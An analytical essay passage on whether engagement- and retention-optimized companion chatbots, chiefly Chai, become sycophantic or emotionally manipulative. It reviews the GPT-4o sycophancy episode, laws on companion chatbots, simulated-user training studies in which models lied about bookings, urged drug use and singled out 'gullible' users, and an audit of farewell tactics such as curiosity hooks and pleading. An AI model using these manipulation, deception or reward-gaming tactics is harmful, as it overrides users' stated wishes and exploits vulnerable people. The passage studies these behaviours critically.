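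Daniel Paleka argues in *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* that a company can also select for retention without training on it. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT run A/B tests on their updates and release those that do well on metrics that probably include retention. If updates changed the model at random, this process would favor those that kept people using the chatbot. Some would do this by making it more helpful, but others might make it flatter users or end each answer by suggesting the next question.

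Paleka concedes that the pressure is weak, since each update carries one bit of information (a yes-or-no answer), and he doubts that it had done much to shape models by then. Chai's best-of-four selection can exert almost as much pressure on every reply, up to 0.92 bits, but an update changes all later replies.

His main example is the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later because it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and fueled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but that the company went ahead because the A/B tests looked good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) investigated the episode for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the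 audience* reproduces a passage in which four employees said that users of the winning version were more likely to come back daily.

The episode supports Paleka's point about selection, since a test that included return visits favored a model that OpenAI soon regretted. It is weaker evidence that retention produced the flattery, because OpenAI suspects the flattery came partly from a reward signal it had added in training, which was based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

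### Other objectives, and what the law requires

That detail complicates the usual remedy, which is to ask people what they want. Milli and colleagues tried this by re-ranking each user's twenty or so tweets based on whether the user had asked for more like them. The new list was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward that side was about as common as in Twitter's list. Breaking ties in favor of less hostile tweets greatly reduced the hostility without narrowing the range of views.

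Researchers have since tested the idea on Facebook. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes an experiment with Meta in which the feed responds to volunteers' feedback over several months. In Tech Policy Press' *Ranking content on signals other than user engagement*, Stray discusses the work of researchers who see "much unrealized potential" in such signals.

For a companion chatbot, when the company asks users for feedback probably matters more than whether it asks. Users rate replies in the moment, when flattery works best, and Kirk's results suggest such ratings fade within a month.

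The law has so far mostly not regulated the objective itself. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and to keep a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging more use, but legislators removed that clause.

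The draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 went further by forbidding providers to make addiction or dependence a design goal and requiring a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Chai's average session lasts 90 minutes, so it would end before either reminder appeared.

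## Does rewarding engagement produce emotionally manipulative chatbots?

When a user says goodbye, rewarding a chatbot for getting further messages conflicts directly with what the user has just said they want. The argument that this reward leads to manipulation is that some replies get an answer by making the user feel guilty, worried or curious, and the reward is the same whatever the user's reason for answering. The system therefore comes to favor these replies, even when the user is trying to leave.

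### Saying goodnight to Chai

Suppose a Chai user says goodnight. If the chatbot replies "Sleep well" and the user doesn't write back, the continuation label marks that reply as a failure. If it replies "Before you go, one more thing", the user will probably ask what it is, and the label marks the reply as a success. Even the response "Stop it, I'm going to bed" would count as a success for the chatbot, because with K = 1, a setting that Irvine and colleagues used, any further message is enough. This example is an inference from the label, not a finding of their paper.

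Chai's own descriptions fit this inference. On its blog, Chai Research lists ending the conversation among the signs of a bad response. When the reward model predicts that a reply will get no response, Beauchamp told Latent Space, "don't bother sending it to the user."

Goodbyes are also common enough to matter. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched conversations with three other chatbots for phrases such as "gtg" and "goodbye". They found a farewell in 11.5%, 11.8% and 23.2% of the chatbots' conversations, and more often in longer ones. Chai Research counted about 6 million ended conversations a day. If its users said goodbye at similar rates, roughly 700,000 to 1.4 million of those conversations included a farewell.

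Chai's best reward model for retention also learned from retries, which would only partly discourage manipulation. Users might regenerate a farewell that is too clingy, but they have little reason to regenerate one that makes them curious.

Best-of-N selection can send a hook only if the chatbot has written one. Suppose 5% of the chatbot's replies to a goodbye contain a hook, and the reward model always scores those replies highest. The user would then receive a hook whenever at least one candidate contained one. The chance of that is about 19% with four candidates (1 − 0.95⁴) and about 56% with sixteen (1 − 0.95¹⁶).

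Irvine and colleagues released models and data, so a researcher could easily check whether Chai's reward model gives hooks higher scores by comparing its scores for "Sleep well" and "Before you go" after the same conversation.

### Training on simulated users

The most direct evidence that training can produce manipulation comes from simulations. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, cite Chai's paper as an example of optimizing for engagement. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. After each round, they trained the model to make the best-rated conversations more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely.

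At first the model behaved well in almost every case. Within a few rounds of training it began to give harmful replies, which grew more extreme as training continued. The trained model told a chef who had survived an overdose that a little heroin before a stressful evening was a great idea. It encouraged a transplant patient to skip the medicine that prevents rejection. When a restaurant's booking system failed, it told the user that the table was booked.

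In another experiment, only 2% of the simulated users in therapy-like chats rewarded harmful replies, and the rest preferred good advice. The model learned to tell the two groups apart. In one example from Williams and colleagues, two users sent identical messages about yelling at a colleague and snapping at their wife, but the model also saw notes on each user's character. It urged the "independent" man to explore the causes of his anger, and told the "gullible" one that his wife should be more submissive. A company that checked only average behavior could easily miss the harmful replies.

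The remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety-training examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the model switched from lying to talking users out of booking. Scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) often didn't change. Adding safety examples improved those scores without removing the harmful behavior in the therapy-like chats.

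The simulated users rewarded manipulation because the researchers had prompted them to. The experiments therefore show that training can produce a model that finds and exploits such users if they exist, but not how many real people are like them. Williams and colleagues answer that a small minority is enough, which is fair if the system can recognize them. In the 2% experiment, the notes on each user made the exploitable ones easy to recognize. When the clues were subtler and half the users were exploitable, the model could still recognize them, though less reliably in some settings. Chai's 2023 reward model took in at most the last 256 tokens of a chat, roughly 200 words, so it could have responded to someone's present distress but not to their history.

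Chai's 2023 method also differed from that of Williams and colleagues in its main label, which rewarded getting another message from the user instead of a good rating. Its selection step did not change the chatbot's weights either. Chai has since adopted reinforcement learning, which is closer to their method.

They also name Chai, which few published critics do. In their ethics statement, they write that the chatbot's behavior in the screenshots Vice published after the Belgian death looks consistent with their own models' behavior. They suggest that it "could have resulted from" Chai's engagement training working against the model's safety training. This is possible, but the chatbot that Irvine and colleagues describe was GPT-J fine-tuned on novels, and it had little or no safety training to work against.

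El and Zou (2025) found a similar pattern in *Moloch's Bargain*, where they trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though they had told the models to be truthful. Their audiences were also simulated, and the models wrote posts rather than acting as companions.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

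De Freitas and colleagues tested six real companion apps for emotional manipulation, which they define as an emotional appeal made after a user has signaled a wish to leave and intended to override that wish. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a farewell from a fixed list, such as "I think I'll log off now". The team collected 200 answers to these farewells from each app, and two of the researchers judged them.

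PolyBuzz gave manipulative answers to 59% of the farewells, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.ai to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app that operates as a public benefit corporation, gave none. The average without Flourish was 37.4%.

The farewells were scripted and came after a few lines of small talk with a stranger, though the paper's abstract calls them "real farewells". The headline rate also includes mild replies. About a third of the replies counted as manipulative suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say without manipulating anyone. Others were harder to defend. In one, the character grabs the user by the arm and says "No, you're not going."

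The researchers next tested whether such lines keep people talking. They had 1,161 adults chat for fifteen minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on GPT-4. Each participant then had to send a farewell, and Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five lines taken from the audit. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read one such exchange from a fictional app and rated whether they would consider quitting it. The table combines the results with how often each tactic appeared in the audit.

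| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Further messages | Further seconds | Intent to quit (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Curiosity hook | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

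(Some replies in the audit used more than one tactic, and 3% simply ignored the goodbye.)

Every tactic worked, and the curiosity hook worked best by far. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the hook raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 but barely changed expected enjoyment. The hook worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a fifteen-minute one.

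The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had kept writing. In 75.4% of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely. After the chatbot pleaded repeatedly, one participant assured it that it had been "more than enough". About a third of those whom Jessie had grabbed by the arm reacted badly, and one asked whether it was threatening them. With K = 1, Chai's continuation label would have marked Jessie's farewell as a success in all 250 conversations.

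The hook kept participants only 82 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye did, in a single conversation. They were paid, and they said goodbye because the researchers told them to. The researchers had also chosen Jessie's lines in advance, so the experiment shows that the lines prolong conversations, but it doesn't show that rewarding engagement produces them.

The ratings of intent to quit are more worrying, because the most effective tactic, the curiosity hook, did not raise them. A company that counted messages would favor the hook, and one that checked retention a month later might find no reason to remove it. The pleading and the restraint would be more likely to fail that check, since they raised intent to quit by 24 and 28 points. However, these ratings came from people who had read a single exchange, and users might soon tire of a hook that appeared every night.

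The table also contains evidence against the engagement explanation. If selection for further messages had shaped these apps' farewells, curiosity hooks should be the most common tactic. Instead, the two most common tactics drew the fewest messages. They look like lines from romantic fiction, which could have come from the models' training text or from the characters the models were playing. These results don't rule out selection, because guilt might work better on someone who has talked to the same companion for a year than on strangers. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics come from optimization, developers' instructions or fine-tuning.

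### Why did Chai have the lowest rate?

Chai has published its method of optimizing for engagement, yet it had the lowest rate of emotional manipulation among the commercial apps, about half that of Character.ai, the next lowest. The gap is 13 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Chai's low rate needs explaining if openly optimizing for engagement tends to make an app one of the most manipulative.

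Part of the answer may be that a company's openness about optimizing for engagement is a poor guide to how hard it does so. All five companies have reason to keep people chatting, and some of the others may train for engagement without publishing papers about it.

The researchers also connected to Chai and Flourish through programming interfaces (APIs), whereas on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai they picked popular characters from the screen. The two apps reached through APIs had the lowest rates. If Chai's API skipped the reward model, or offered tamer characters than its users prefer, the audit would understate what those users see. Flourish's rate of zero probably has more to do with its purpose than with the API.

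Another possibility is that Chai's measures of engagement discourage clinginess. Chai AI describes its chatbot training as "optimizing for user retention", and pleading that gets one more message tonight may lose a user by the end of the month. Chai Research also found that users retried around 20% of replies and edited 3%, so the company quickly gets many signs of dissatisfaction. This is the most plausible of the explanations based on Chai's methods, but if it is correct, curiosity hooks should survive the training. The audit found only 27 manipulative replies from Chai, too few to test that.

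Moderation probably explains less. Chai has found safety and retention compatible. In its 2023 moderation study, Lu and colleagues reported that blocking unsafe replies raised retention, and that further fine-tuning on safer literature raised it by 13.7% over the original chatbot. But the filter they used to clean their training data screened for hate, sexual content and violence. It might catch a character who grabs the user's arm, but a line such as "I need you" falls outside those categories.

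Chai's safety framework has the same gap. Lu and colleagues explain that before a new character goes live, Chai runs thousands of logged conversations through it and uses an automatic classifier to check a sample of its replies. Chai could use this system to screen for manipulative farewells by including conversations that end in a goodbye and training the classifier to detect them.

A low rate also doesn't show that the reward model was harmless, because nobody measured the same chatbot without it. If the reward model always scored manipulative farewells highest, choosing among four candidates would raise the rate from 3.6% to Chai's 13.5%. Choosing among sixteen would raise it to 13.5% from just 0.9%. But the chatbot might also write them 13.5% of the time without any selection. Auditors would have to repeat the test with the reward model switched off to tell these cases apart.

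A farewell test can miss tactics that work earlier in the conversation, such as ending every message with a question. A user who always has a question to answer may put off saying goodbye, and the audit began only once the user had said it. This tactic came up in the podcast episode that Chai sponsored, and MLST lists "attention hacking" among the episode's themes. MLST's summary is weak evidence about Chai's own models, because it presents such questions as a hazard of engagement training in general and because the episode was what MLST calls "essentially a sponsored advert", from which some discussion of possible harms "got edited out".
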